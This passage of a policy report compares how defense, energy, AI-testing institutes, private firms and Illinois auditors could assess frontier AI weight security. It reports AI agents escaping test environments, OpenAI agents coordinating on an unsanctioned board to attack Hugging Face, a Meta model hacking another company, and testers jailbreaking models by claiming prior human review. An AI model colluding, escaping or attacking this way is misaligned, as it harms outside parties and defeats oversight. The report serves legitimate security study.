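DCSA's manual covers classified information. Suppliers also hold unclassified material that a foreign military would want, such as engineering drawings. The government calls this controlled unclassified information, and contracts have long required companies to protect it. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general found that companies did not do so consistently. The Pentagon responded with the three-level Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), as GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) explains.

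| Level | Information to protect | Requirements | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Routine contract information | 15 | The company, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110, from NIST SP 800-171 | The company or a private assessor, every 3 years |
| 3 | The most critical of that information | The same 110, plus 24 from NIST SP 800-172 | Government assessors, every 3 years |

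Level 3 comes closest to what a frontier developer needs, because its extra requirements come from SP 800-172, which NIST wrote to counter advanced persistent threats. They include a round-the-clock security operations center, a search for intruders who are already inside, and a penetration test at least once a year. The Pentagon left out 11 of the publication's 35 requirements, and two of the omissions matter for weights: approval by two people for critical operations, and enhanced screening of staff. The draft SL5 standard requires both, since a trusted engineer may be the easiest route to the weights. RAND uses the 110 requirements of Level 2 as one of its benchmarks for SL3, so even a Level 3 certificate would leave a company far from SL5.

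The Level 3 assessors work for the Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center, or DIBCAC. Its director, Nick DelRosso, told Federal News Network (2026) in May that requests were starting to come in and that a few assessments were on the calendar. He did not say how many assessors he has. He said contractors struggle most with multifactor authentication and with using validated encryption. He also said that "no assessor is going to be able to know all technology," and that when his assessors meet an unfamiliar product, they identify the requirement and its objectives, then have the contractor explain or demonstrate how the product meets them.

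The method is sensible for a new brand of firewall, because the assessor knows what any firewall should do. It works less well for a training cluster. An engineer could show that the accelerators encrypt their traffic, and the assessor could mark that requirement as met. But no requirement would prompt the assessor to ask about composition attacks on the accelerators' code, so the assessor would need to know about them already.

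The contractor also sets the scope of the assessment. Beforehand, it identifies the systems that hold sensitive information and describes them in a security plan, which would not include a copy of the weights that a researcher had made and forgotten.

Level 2 depends on private assessors. There were 92 authorized firms in December 2025, according to ExecutiveGov, and Federal News Network reports that tens of thousands of suppliers might need evaluation. If 30,000 suppliers needed a certificate every three years, each firm would have to do about two assessments a week. GAO found that the Pentagon had not documented how it would handle a shortage of assessors.

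The Pentagon's inspector general (DoD OIG) warned in *Audit of the DoD’s Process for Authorizing Third‑Party Organizations* that without an effective process for authorizing third-party assessment firms, the Pentagon couldn't be sure they were qualified. It also wanted the accreditation body to verify the employment status of the certified assessors at every authorized firm, and to revoke a firm's authorization if it could not.

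### A rollout on hold

The Pentagon began adding CMMC requirements to contracts on November 10, 2025. It planned to make private Level 2 assessments standard a year later and to introduce Level 3 in November 2027. On July 13, 2026, it suspended the next phase and began a 60-day review. Wakeman (2026) reported in *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review* that self-assessments would continue. In a September 3 memo, the Pentagon told contracting officers to remove the requirement for third-party assessments, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2*.

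The suspension also covers the program's top level, so new solicitations may not require a Level 3 assessment by DIBCAC, according to BDO's *CMMC Phase II Rollout Suspension*. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) explains that government-led evaluations continue, but against the 110 basic requirements. Level 3, the part of the program written to counter advanced state attackers, has therefore barely started.

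Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported in late October that the Pentagon's task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps. The pause was still in force when small contractors testified in Congress on November 18. One of them, Lyndon Lattie, who runs a five-person company, had received a quote of just under $200,000 to prepare for and pass a Level 2 assessment, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*.

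Contractors complained mainly about the program's cost, but that complaint hardly applies to a frontier developer, which might spend more on a single rack of accelerators. They also complained that agencies mark information inconsistently, so companies end up securing whole packages of data when only a small part is sensitive. A developer faces the same problem when it decides which models and files need its strictest protection.

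With private assessments on hold, the Pentagon relies more on companies' own reports. On November 3, 2026, the Justice Department announced a $13 million settlement with two related aerospace contractors, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) describes allegations that the companies had no proper security plans for long stretches between 2018 and 2024, stored sensitive documents for 20 months with a cloud provider without making sure it met federal requirements, and submitted inaccurate assessments of their own security. The government did not allege a breach. The settlement does not prove the allegations, but the threat of a large penalty gives suppliers a reason to report honestly. The False Claims Act would not apply to a frontier developer that overstated its security to the public unless it had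 also made the claim to get federal money.

### How the Energy Department tests its weapons sites

Private contractors run the Energy Department's three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. The department's Office of Enterprise Assessments inspects the laboratories and the factories that make weapons parts. Its inspectors don't report to the offices that manage the sites.

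Physical tests start from a classified document called the design basis threat, which describes the attackers a site must be able to defeat. In a force-on-force exercise, a team plays those attackers against the site's guards, using weapons that fire laser pulses and sensors that register hits. The inspectors check whether the guards stop the team before it reaches its target. Specialists from the office also try to break into the sites' computer networks, sometimes without warning.

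These tests produce better evidence than a list of controls because they simulate a known attacker with a definite goal, and inspectors can see whether the guards fail. RAND's elite red team for SL3 would apply the same approach to model weights.

Even so, the tests can mislead. In a 2003 exercise at Y-12, a Tennessee plant that stores bomb-grade uranium, the defenders did unusually well. The department's inspector general later found that two guards had seen computer simulations of the attacks beforehand. In July 2012 three peace activists, one an 82-year-old nun, cut through the plant's fences at night and reached the outer wall of the uranium store. Guards heard them hammering on it and assumed it was maintenance work. The inspector general found that important security equipment was out of order and that federal overseers had missed early signs of trouble.

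A developer's security staff would also be more alert in the week of a planned test if they knew the date. That is a reason not to tell them, since the test should show whether they would ignore a strange data transfer on an ordinary Sunday.

Good perimeters didn't stop insiders either. In the 1990s Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist authorized to use the laboratory's weapons simulation codes, moved large amounts of them onto an unclassified computer and portable tapes. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling secrets in 2000, and prosecutors dropped the other 58. Nobody showed that a foreign government got the files. But a researcher who copies weights to a laptop does much the same thing, and the laboratories have had more than two decades to think about how to prevent it.

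### Frontier models on laboratory computers

The laboratories may also have people who understand both large clusters and state attackers. Livermore's El Capitan, a supercomputer with more than 44,000 accelerators, runs classified simulations of nuclear weapons. Many AI companies train models using Slurm, a job scheduler that began at Livermore, so a laboratory engineer would know where to look for weak points in a developer's scheduler. The laboratories have counterintelligence officers, and everyone with access to weapons secrets gets regular briefings about foreign spies.

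OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers from all three weapons laboratories. Los Alamos says it moved Venado to a classified network later that year. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes the models as a way to accelerate national security research. It does not cover how the laboratory guards the weights, or whether anyone has tried to steal them in a test.

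Hosting a model gives laboratory staff the same practice in handling weights that the NSA would get from running one on its own hardware, but neither gives experience in training models. The staff also have to restrict who can read the files and plan for eventually deleting them.

The National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency that oversees the weapons laboratories, has also tested whether Anthropic's Claude models reveal dangerous nuclear information. Those tests examine the models' answers, so they add little to the agency's ability to judge whether the weights are secure.

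Hosting a frontier model also makes the laboratories a more attractive target. Their classified weapons networks are not connected to the internet, although CSIS notes that this does not make them immune to attack. The laboratories also have less restricted systems for research, data preparation and work with outside partners. The administration plans to build an American Science Cloud to make laboratory data easier to share with companies and universities, and every new partner gives intruders another way in. CSIS also says that an attempt to steal a company's model could look like an attempt to spy on nuclear weapons, so the United States might respond more harshly. That prospect might deter some thieves, but it also raises the risk of a dangerous misunderstanding.

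### Moving these methods to an AI company

None of these systems applies automatically to a frontier developer without government work. A developer with a classified contract might open a small cleared office near Washington. DCSA would inspect that office but would have no authority over the cluster in another state that holds the most valuable weights.

| Feature of an AI company | DCSA inspection | Supplier certification | Energy Department testing |
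|---|---|---|---|
| Rents computers in a shared cloud | Expects control over rooms and machines that hold secrets | Checks the provider against a federal baseline | Testers would need the provider's permission |
| Employs many foreign citizens | Clearances normally require US citizenship | No general citizenship rule | Laboratories keep foreign scientists on unclassified work |
| Changes its software daily | Specialists approve a described system | One check every three years | Teams can repeat a test at short notice |
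| Has no classified contract | No authority | Applies only to defense suppliers | No authority without an agreement |

The shared cloud is a hard problem for all three. The developer may not know which technicians enter the building or who else uses the machines, and it can't authorize attacks on another company's equipment. Large providers already run separate regions for classified government work, so they have experience with such inspections, but training a frontier model there would take far more accelerators than an ordinary government customer needs.

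DCSA's rules are least suited to an AI company's staff. Most developers could not exclude foreign researchers without losing people they depend on, and getting security clearances for American staff takes time. The Energy Department's experience is more helpful, because the weapons laboratories employ foreign scientists but keep them out of the parts of a site that hold secrets. A developer could use the same arrangement for the enclaves that hold its model weights, admitting a small vetted group and leaving most research outside.

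Daily software changes are a bigger problem for certificates than for tests. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, wants CMMC to become more dynamic and less focused on single points in time, according to SC Media. An Energy Department team could repeat its test after each major change, though the developer would have to pay for the interruption.

NSPM-11 offers a way around the lack of authority, because its voluntary partnerships can include the Energy Department. A laboratory could lend a developer a few cluster engineers and a tester from Enterprise Assessments for a month. The developer would gain people with experience protecting both computers and secrets, and the department would learn how a frontier company trains its models.

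### Military-grade security and the limits of a checklist

Some writers want to go much further than voluntary partnerships. Arnold (2025) argues in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that developers of the most powerful models resemble private nuclear facilities more than ordinary technology companies. He writes that commercial firms can't defend themselves against a determined state, and that arresting spies after a theft is too late. He cites a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI that describes how hackers could reconstruct the design of a small model from the power its hardware consumes.

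Arnold would leave low-risk models alone and require transparency and safety tests for medium-risk models. For the riskiest, he proposes data centers that the government audits, federal clearances for staff, continuous security training, and a new classification system that treats models and the methods for building them as state secrets. If weights were classified, DCSA or a similar agency would have both the authority and the duty to inspect the places that hold them.

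Auditing is the weak point. DCSA has been doing roughly a third of its inspections, and the Pentagon has suspended its toughest network checks. A new agency could have more money and staff, but its auditors would still need to know what to look for in a cluster, and secrecy would make it harder to hire engineers who do. Activists with simple tools got to the wall at Y-12, one of the nuclear facilities that the proposal treats as a model of precaution.

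Davies said at a conference in September 2026 that "Compliance doesn't equal security", MeriTalk reported. Her remark is weak evidence on its own because she was explaining feedback from contractors, many of whom wanted relief from the rules. CISA's 2023 exercise is stronger evidence, because its testers went undetected for five months at an agency that federal law required to follow NIST's catalog of controls.

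Suppose that only ten of 100 companies could stop a particular intelligence service. All ten pass an audit, but so do 60 of the other 90, because they have the right documents and settings. A company that passes then has a one in seven chance of being among the ten. Now suppose that a red team imitating the service steals the weights from 80 of the 90 weaker companies and from none of the strong ones. Half of the 20 remaining companies are strong. The numbers are invented, and a real red team would be less capable than the service it imitates, but the example shows why a test that weak companies usually fail is better evidence of security than a certificate that most of them can get.

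A control list is still useful because it lets testers assume that basic controls are in place, so they don't spend time finding problems such as shared administrator passwords. It can also require the test itself, as CMMC Level 3 does with its yearly penetration test. But Level 3 does not require testers to try to steal a particular file using the methods of a particular intelligence service, so an AI company that adopted the list would have to add that requirement.

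## Government AI testing institutes in the United States and Britain

Staff at two government testing institutes routinely run large AI models, which an inspector of defense suppliers may never have done. The institutes are CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the US Commerce Department, and the AI Security Institute (AISI), part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Both test frontier models with the developers' consent, but neither government set up its institute to judge whether a thief could steal a model.

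### CAISI's mandate and agreements

The Biden administration founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. An executive order in late September 2026 directed agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. For now the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one, so the center's subject has not changed.

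The U.S. Department of Commerce made CAISI the industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI and for research on securing it. The department also told CAISI to work with the rest of NIST on guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems. That task gives CAISI a reason to study weight theft, and Guo and Tomlinson's July draft on AI data centers fits the task well.

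Most of CAISI's known work is testing models. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic when it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. According to CAISI, developers frequently provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which lets testers see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. Testers also try to get past the safeguards. In earlier work with Anthropic, they did so by claiming that a human had already reviewed a request or by substituting characters, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). Anthropic then fixed those weaknesses.

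CAISI's May announcement covers evaluations, research and information sharing, and allows for testing in classified settings. It does not mention tests of a developer's network, staff or buildings, so CAISI would probably need a separate agreement before it could test a developer's defenses by trying to steal model weights.

CAISI also convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, made up of experts from several agencies who give feedback on CAISI's evaluations and may take part in them. The agencies first represented, in late 2024, included the NSA, CISA, and the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories. They employ people who know how states break into computer systems and people who run very large computers. The task force deals with the national security risks of AI models, but CAISI could use the same contacts to assemble a team for assessing weight security.

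### Money, computing and independence

Congress gave CAISI $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund brought the total to about $15 million. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that to carry out the tasks in the administration's AI Action Plan, a "limited" CAISI would need $26 million a year and a fully equipped one $84 million. It judged that even the limited version would lack the capacity to "proactively protect AI IP from security threats". Weights are a large part of that IP, so at its present size CAISI would have to take people off model testing to help protect weights.

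The center may get more money. The administration requested $27 million for fiscal year 2027, and a House bill would provide $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, said at a July hearing that the center would eventually need closer to $100 million.

CAISI's budget limits both its staff and its computing power. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overhead, so $15 million would pay for about 43 people with nothing left over. IFP also budgets computing at 8 percent of staff and overhead costs, which comes to about $6 million a year for the equipped center and about $1 million at today's budget. Assuming an accelerator rents for $2.50 an hour, $1 million would rent about 46 for a full year. Moonshot recommends at least 64 for serving its Kimi K3 model.

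Jessica Ji, a Georgetown University analyst, also says that CAISI doesn't have the technical staff or computing power of the big technology companies, according to Gold's *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*. The shortage of computing power matters less when a developer runs its own model for the testers, but it limits how much practice CAISI's staff can get running large models themselves, which is the experience a weight-security assessor needs.

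The center's place in government is also unsettled. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job, partly because he had worked at Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). In June, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out Trump's executive order on testing, according to a Wall Street Journal story that appeared in Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The White House also had CAISI take down its May announcement. NSPM-11 makes the defense, energy and intelligence chiefs responsible for helping companies secure their models, but gives no such role to Commerce, which employs CAISI's machine-learning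 staff.

Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the AP in November that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center. A developer thinking of showing CAISI its security weaknesses would want to know whether that office could read the findings. Others told the AP that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and money.

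### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain set up its institute in November 2023, also under the name AI Safety Institute, and renamed it in February 2025. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The AP puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's. Transformer includes the federal loan in CAISI's funding and the AP does not, so the two ratios imply similar budgets for AISI, about $90 million (six times $15 million) and $80 million (eight times $10 million). AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to Britain's public AI supercomputers, which gives its staff more opportunity to run large models on hardware they control.

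AISI has no regulatory powers either, and it depends on developers for early access to their models. It has an agreement with CAISI to share research and testing. According to Transformer, OpenAI's account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's account of Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. This suggests AISI is the more productive tester, but the companies decide which findings to publish, and some of CAISI's work may be classified.

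AISI tests hacking ability partly on "cyber ranges", practice networks built for models to attack. One imitates a corporate network and takes 32 steps to complete, from gaining a first foothold to taking full control. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The range had no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. The result therefore shows that the model can link many steps of an attack, but not whether it would succeed against a well-defended company.

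The institute's safeguards researchers study how hard it is to make a model give harmful help. In December 2025 AISI said its experts had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that works across many harmful requests, for every system they had tested. But the effort required had risen, going from about 10 minutes to more than 7 hours for biological misuse between two models released six months apart. These findings help a developer stop dangerous customers but not a thief, who can retrain a stolen model to stop refusing.

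### Why testing a model doesn't test its defenses

AISI would get the same score on a test of a model's hacking ability wherever the developer kept the weights, because the test measures only the model. A theft test measures the company's security, so its result can change overnight if an administrator opens a connection and forgets to close it.

A theft test also requires much broader consent than a model test, including the cloud provider's, as described earlier. To test a model, the institute needs an account on the developer's system and enough computing time. Model tests are also easier to score because testers can repeat a task a hundred times and count the successes, which they can't do with a year-long intrusion against the same company.

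But model test results are useful to whoever assesses the defenses. Under the draft SL5 standard, each company decides which of its models need the strongest protection. An institute that has tested an unreleased model can tell the assessor whether it is much better at hacking than the company's released model. If it is, and the company did not select it for the strongest protection, the assessor can ask why.

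| Skill | How the institutes use it now | Value for judging weight security |
|---|---|---|
| Running large models | Testing finished models | Carries over, but training clusters are more complicated |
| Building secure test environments | Keeping AI agents inside a sealed system | Carries over; a thief can use many of the same exits |
| Understanding serving systems | Probing the filters and interfaces around a model | Carries over to finding where weights are loaded and what can leave |
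| Directing models that hack | Setting them loose on practice networks | Helps search for flaws before human testers start |
| Intruding into corporate networks | Designing imitation networks | Carries over poorly to a live company with defenders |
| Finding tampered hardware | Not part of model testing | Does not carry over |
| Recruiting insiders, or spotting it | Not part of model testing | Does not carry over |

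Experience with secure test environments may be the most valuable skill in the table. A tester who runs a powerful agent with its safeguards removed has to find every route out of the environment, such as a forgotten network connection, a shared password or a software download service that reaches the internet. A thief could move weights out through the same routes. Developers get this wrong too. Some of Anthropic's test machines had access to the internet because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner, while its models had been told they were in an offline simulation, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*.

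Some of CAISI's testing already resembles ordinary hacking. In 2025 OpenAI said the center had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a trick that hijacked the agent could have taken remote control of the machine the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI's staff had to understand both the model and the software around it, as they would when examining a system that runs a model and holds its weights.

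Assessing a company's whole network is a large step beyond testing models. Testing models doesn't teach a machine-learning engineer the patient methods of CISA's red team, how to find an implant in an accelerator, or how to notice that a foreign service has begun to cultivate a researcher.

### The October 2026 incident practices

CAISI, the NSA and CISA have combined their knowledge at least once, in a document that lists ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while developers train and evaluate AI agents. NIST released it on October 16, 2026, after several developers said that summer that their models had escaped from test environments. According to ExecutiveGov, the practices draw on NIST's guidance for handling security incidents and CAISI's experience of running secure tests. A task group from NIST's consortium of AI organizations also gave feedback.

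The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take significant, uninstructed actions that break the operator's limits or weaken human oversight. An agent that emails an outsider or makes a payment without permission could qualify. The agencies group the ten practices into five stages, which National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes in detail.

| Stage | Main recommendations | Use against a human thief |
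|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Give agents as little access as possible; route traffic through a monitored gateway; restrict ways to copy weights | Closes routes that a hacker could also use |
| Detect | Monitor the model, its surrounding software, the machine and the network; plant "canaries", bait that raises an alarm when touched | Can reveal an intruder who is exploring the network |
| Respond | Keep weights, checkpoints and tamper-resistant logs; shut down the affected agents and pause similar ones; cancel exposed passwords | Helps reconstruct a theft |
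| Recover | Rebuild from verified copies; replay the incident to check the new controls | Removes many software backdoors |
| Report | Tell affected parties and, where the law requires it, CISA; voluntarily share details with CAISI and the NSA | Could show the same attacker at several companies |

The first stage directly addresses weight theft. Operators should pay particular attention to channels through which an agent could copy weights or run a model without monitoring, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The agencies also tell operators to have people and AI systems attack the controls before relying on them, and to bring in independent outside auditors. Doing all of this would make a developer's test environment harder to steal from.

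The advice to keep evidence could create a new weakness, because after each serious incident the developer may hold another set of weights and checkpoints that investigators need to open. Those copies need the same protection as the originals, and an assessor should ask where they are and when they will be deleted.

The largest omission comes from the agencies' definition, under which an action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. If a foreign intelligence service hid instructions in a document, and an agent read them and copied the weights to an outside server, the new definition would exclude the theft as an ordinary cybersecurity incident. In the first hour, though, the developer's staff wouldn't know that an adversary had directed the agent. They would see an agent copying weights, and they would need the same logs and shutdown switch in either case.

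None of the ten practices deals with recruited employees, altered hardware or break-ins. A co-founder of Mitiga, a security company, argues in TechRadar that the monitoring advice also overlooks the accounts, access tokens and permissions through which an agent acts. His company has a commercial interest in the subject, but CISA's exercises support his argument. Neither of the infrastructure organizations it tested in parallel had restricted the cloud accounts that software uses.

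The agencies may later cover deliberate attacks in another document. At a workshop in May, NIST proposed separate work on attacks against AI systems and on AI misuse or malfunction. It is considering updating its main incident guide to include a part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly another on unintended harm, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

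### How Britain divides the work

Britain splits the relevant knowledge among three public bodies. AISI has expertise in AI models. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organizations on computer and network security and helps them respond to major attacks. It belongs to GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, so it can draw on intelligence about foreign hackers. The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) belongs to MI5, the domestic security service, and advises on physical and personnel security, including insider threats.

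A London AI developer might discover that a researcher has left a copy of its model weights in a cloud account, and that a foreign consultancy has offered one of its engineers generous pay for a "market survey". The NCSC's specialists could help find the cloud account and judge who might have reached it. The consultancy's offer would be a matter for the NPSA, which knows how foreign intelligence services approach people, and MI5 could investigate. AISI could assess whether the copy was a complete, working model and how dangerous it would be if stolen.

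Inspecting the inside of an accelerator is harder to assign to a British agency. The NPSA can advise on deliveries and storage and the NCSC on firmware, but neither job includes taking the hardware apart. A British assessment would also need a hardware laboratory, as an American one would.

The three bodies have connections. AISI works with the NCSC, and in September 2025 the government appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ as the institute's interim director, Transformer reports. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. The NCSC and the NPSA jointly advise young technology companies on protecting their ideas from foreign states. These links would make it easier to assemble a team, but they are not evidence that the three have reviewed any developer's weight security together. If they had, they would have good reason to keep the findings confidential,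 because a published list of weaknesses would help thieves.

The NCSC also works closely with the American agencies. In May 2026 it joined the NSA, CISA and the Australian, Canadian and New Zealand cybersecurity agencies in publishing guidance on adopting AI agents (CISA, 2026). That guidance is for organizations that use agents, while a weight-security review would look at the companies that build them.

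Geography limits what a British team could examine. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but Google's data centers are spread across many countries. British advisers could inspect the offices where researchers work and the accounts they use. If the weights were stored on a cluster in the United States, the advisers would need the company's permission to examine it, and probably help from an American agency. Without that access, they would see only part of the route a thief might take.

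## Private specialists, outside auditors and mixed teams

A developer can hire a private firm without waiting for an agency to offer help, agree on a list of systems to test, and have testers at work within weeks. The firm still needs to know the attacker, understand machine-learning infrastructure, have the skill and permission to test, and see all the relevant systems. Private specialists tend to know more than government advisers about the infrastructure but less about the attackers.

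### What specialist firms know

Irregular is a security company that works mainly on frontier AI. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the RAND report that defined SL1 to SL5, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*. The RAND report's author list (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, *Securing AI Model Weights*) gives his employer as Pattern Labs, Irregular's earlier name. Pattern Labs also worked with Anthropic on a design paper about confidential inference. Writing the report and the design paper required knowledge of how a cluster loads and protects weights.

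Some of Irregular's public tests, like the British institute's, measure models and not the defenses around them. According to Mint's *AI national security threat*, Irregular reported that a model from the Chinese developer Z.AI carried out complex cyberattacks in simulations and repeatedly ignored safety instructions in separate tests. Irregular does not appear to have published a grade for any named developer's defenses against theft, so outsiders have to judge the firm more by its expertise than by its record.

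Private firms learn about state hackers largely by investigating their break-ins. In December 2020 FireEye, an American security company, disclosed that a state had broken into its network and stolen its red teams' tools. Its investigators traced the break-in to a tampered update of SolarWinds, a network-management product, which had also let the hackers into several federal departments. The US government later blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service. FireEye found the operation after the government had missed it for months, but only once the hackers had stolen its tools.

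Investigators like FireEye's see only the operations that somebody noticed, so a test they build from those cases will imitate the methods a service used when it got caught. An intelligence agency may know about methods that no target has detected.

A signed contract may not give testers all the permission they need. In September 2019, sheriff's deputies in Iowa arrested two testers from Coalfire, a security firm, inside a county courthouse at night. The state's court administration had hired them, but the county owned the building. Prosecutors dropped the last charges in January 2020. A developer that rents space in a data center is in much the same position as the court administration, because it doesn't own the building either.

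Other private specialists cover routes that software testers ignore. For example, companies that sweep rooms for listening devices have long sold their services to businesses. In October 2026 OpenAI fired an engineer after his arrest for allegedly hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room, Mint reports. A radio detector can't find a recorder that doesn't transmit, so the sweepers would have to search the room thoroughly. An assessment limited to the computer network would miss the recorder.

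### Meta's statement about Irregular

In August 2026 Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had led to one of Meta's models hacking another company. If Meta's account is right, the incident is evidence against Irregular's ability to build a sealed test environment, a skill that matters for weight security.

It is weaker evidence about whether Irregular can judge a client's defenses. Meta made the statement and had an interest in blaming a contractor. The statement doesn't establish whether Meta's own staff checked the setup, or how many other tests Irregular has run without trouble. Reviewing is also a different job from building, because a reviewer examines somebody else's finished system and doesn't have to get it running before a deadline. Developers lose control of their own agents too. OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

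A developer considering hiring Irregular should ask what failed and what the firm has changed since. It should also have someone else inspect the assessor's equipment before a test starts, particularly if the testers plan to use an AI model to do the hacking. A model that strays outside the agreed systems could attack the developer's customers or suppliers.

### What developers have disclosed

Frontier developers say little about who checks their security. OpenAI announced in March 2025 that SpecterOps, a firm that specializes in simulated attacks, was continuously testing its corporate, cloud and production environments, but it gave no findings. OpenAI also raised its top reward for outsiders who report flaws from $20,000 to $100,000. Reward programs bring in many more testers than one contract can, but they normally forbid tricking employees or entering buildings.

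OpenAI and Anthropic also have SOC 2 reports, in which an accounting firm checks a company's controls over customer data. Companies usually share these reports only with customers who agree to keep them confidential. The criteria come from the professional body for American accountants and don't include a test against a foreign intelligence service. In the 2024 version of its safety policy, Anthropic said it expected more for its riskier models: independent checks of its assumptions about attackers, an audit of a sample of its controls, and tests by renowned red teams. The policy described a plan and didn't identify any reviewers or include any findings.

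A much fuller outside review followed the Hugging Face attack. In August 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its own investigation of how OpenAI's agents had behaved. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR examined the agents, not the protection of OpenAI's weights, but it still published detailed findings about events inside a developer's systems, so secrecy does not rule out every kind of disclosure.

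A developer could publish a useful summary of a theft test without helping thieves. It might read: "Ten testers spent 12 weeks imitating an OC4 group, starting with a contractor's account. They copied a decoy weight file. We have closed the route they used. The test did not cover our cloud provider's staff." Customers and legislators would learn which attacker the testers imitated, what access they started with, and what the test left out. Using a decoy avoids creating another copy of the real weights to guard.

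### What Illinois auditors have to check

On July 6, 2026, Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of AI developers, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, from January 1, 2028, hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it meets the law's framework requirements, including following its own framework.

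One of the ten things the framework must describe is the developer's "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against unauthorized transfer or modification by insiders or outsiders. An Illinois auditor therefore has to look at weight security, but the law doesn't specify which attackers the defenses must stop or set a minimum level of protection. Suppose one developer promises to stop criminals and does so, while another promises to stop foreign intelligence services and falls a little short. The first could get a clean report and the second a list of deviations, although the second has the stronger defenses, which would give both a reason to promise less.

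The word "unreleased" is also ambiguous. It may mean weights that the developer has not published for download, which would include most frontier models, or models that have not yet reached customers, which would exclude the weights behind the developer's best-selling product. An auditor would need to settle this before deciding which servers to examine.

| Condition for a credible assessment | What the Illinois law provides |
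|---|---|
| Knowledge of the attacker | No requirement |
| Knowledge of machine-learning infrastructure | Experience employing or contracting experts in "the safety of frontier models", who may know little about clusters |
| Skill and permission to test | Generally accepted auditing standards; no stated right to attack systems |
| Access | All materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents |

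The access rule is the strongest part. The developer can't refuse to show the auditor a relevant document, though it can insist that the auditor read it on the premises, take no notes and remove nothing. The developer must publish a redacted report and a summary within 30 days. State officials get the redacted version, and DLA Piper found no provision giving them an explicit right to see the rest. The passages on weight security are the most likely to be redacted, with good reason. An Illinois official might therefore learn that a developer complied, but not which defenses the auditor examined.

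The law also has few requirements for thefts that have already happened. A developer must report a theft of weights within 72 hours only if it results in death or injury. A foreign service that copied a model and used it to train its own would not trigger that duty.

One provision of the Illinois law does help. It bars a large developer from making materially false statements about whether it follows its framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. DLA Piper puts the law's maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for repeated ones. Unlike the False Claims Act, the provision covers what an AI company tells the public. But a developer has to make a specific claim about weights before anyone can show it is false.

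Critics of the bill worried about who would do the audits. In May the Senate Republican leader, John Curran, said he saw nothing to stop his next-door neighbor from being an auditor, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Legislators then added rules on who may audit. A representative of TechNet, an industry group, still objected that the law would require private actors to make "highly subjective determinations". The objection is partly valid for weight security, since even RAND's experts disagreed about whether any defenses could stop the strongest attackers. But the law mostly requires auditors to check whether a company did what it said in writing it would do, which is much less subjective.

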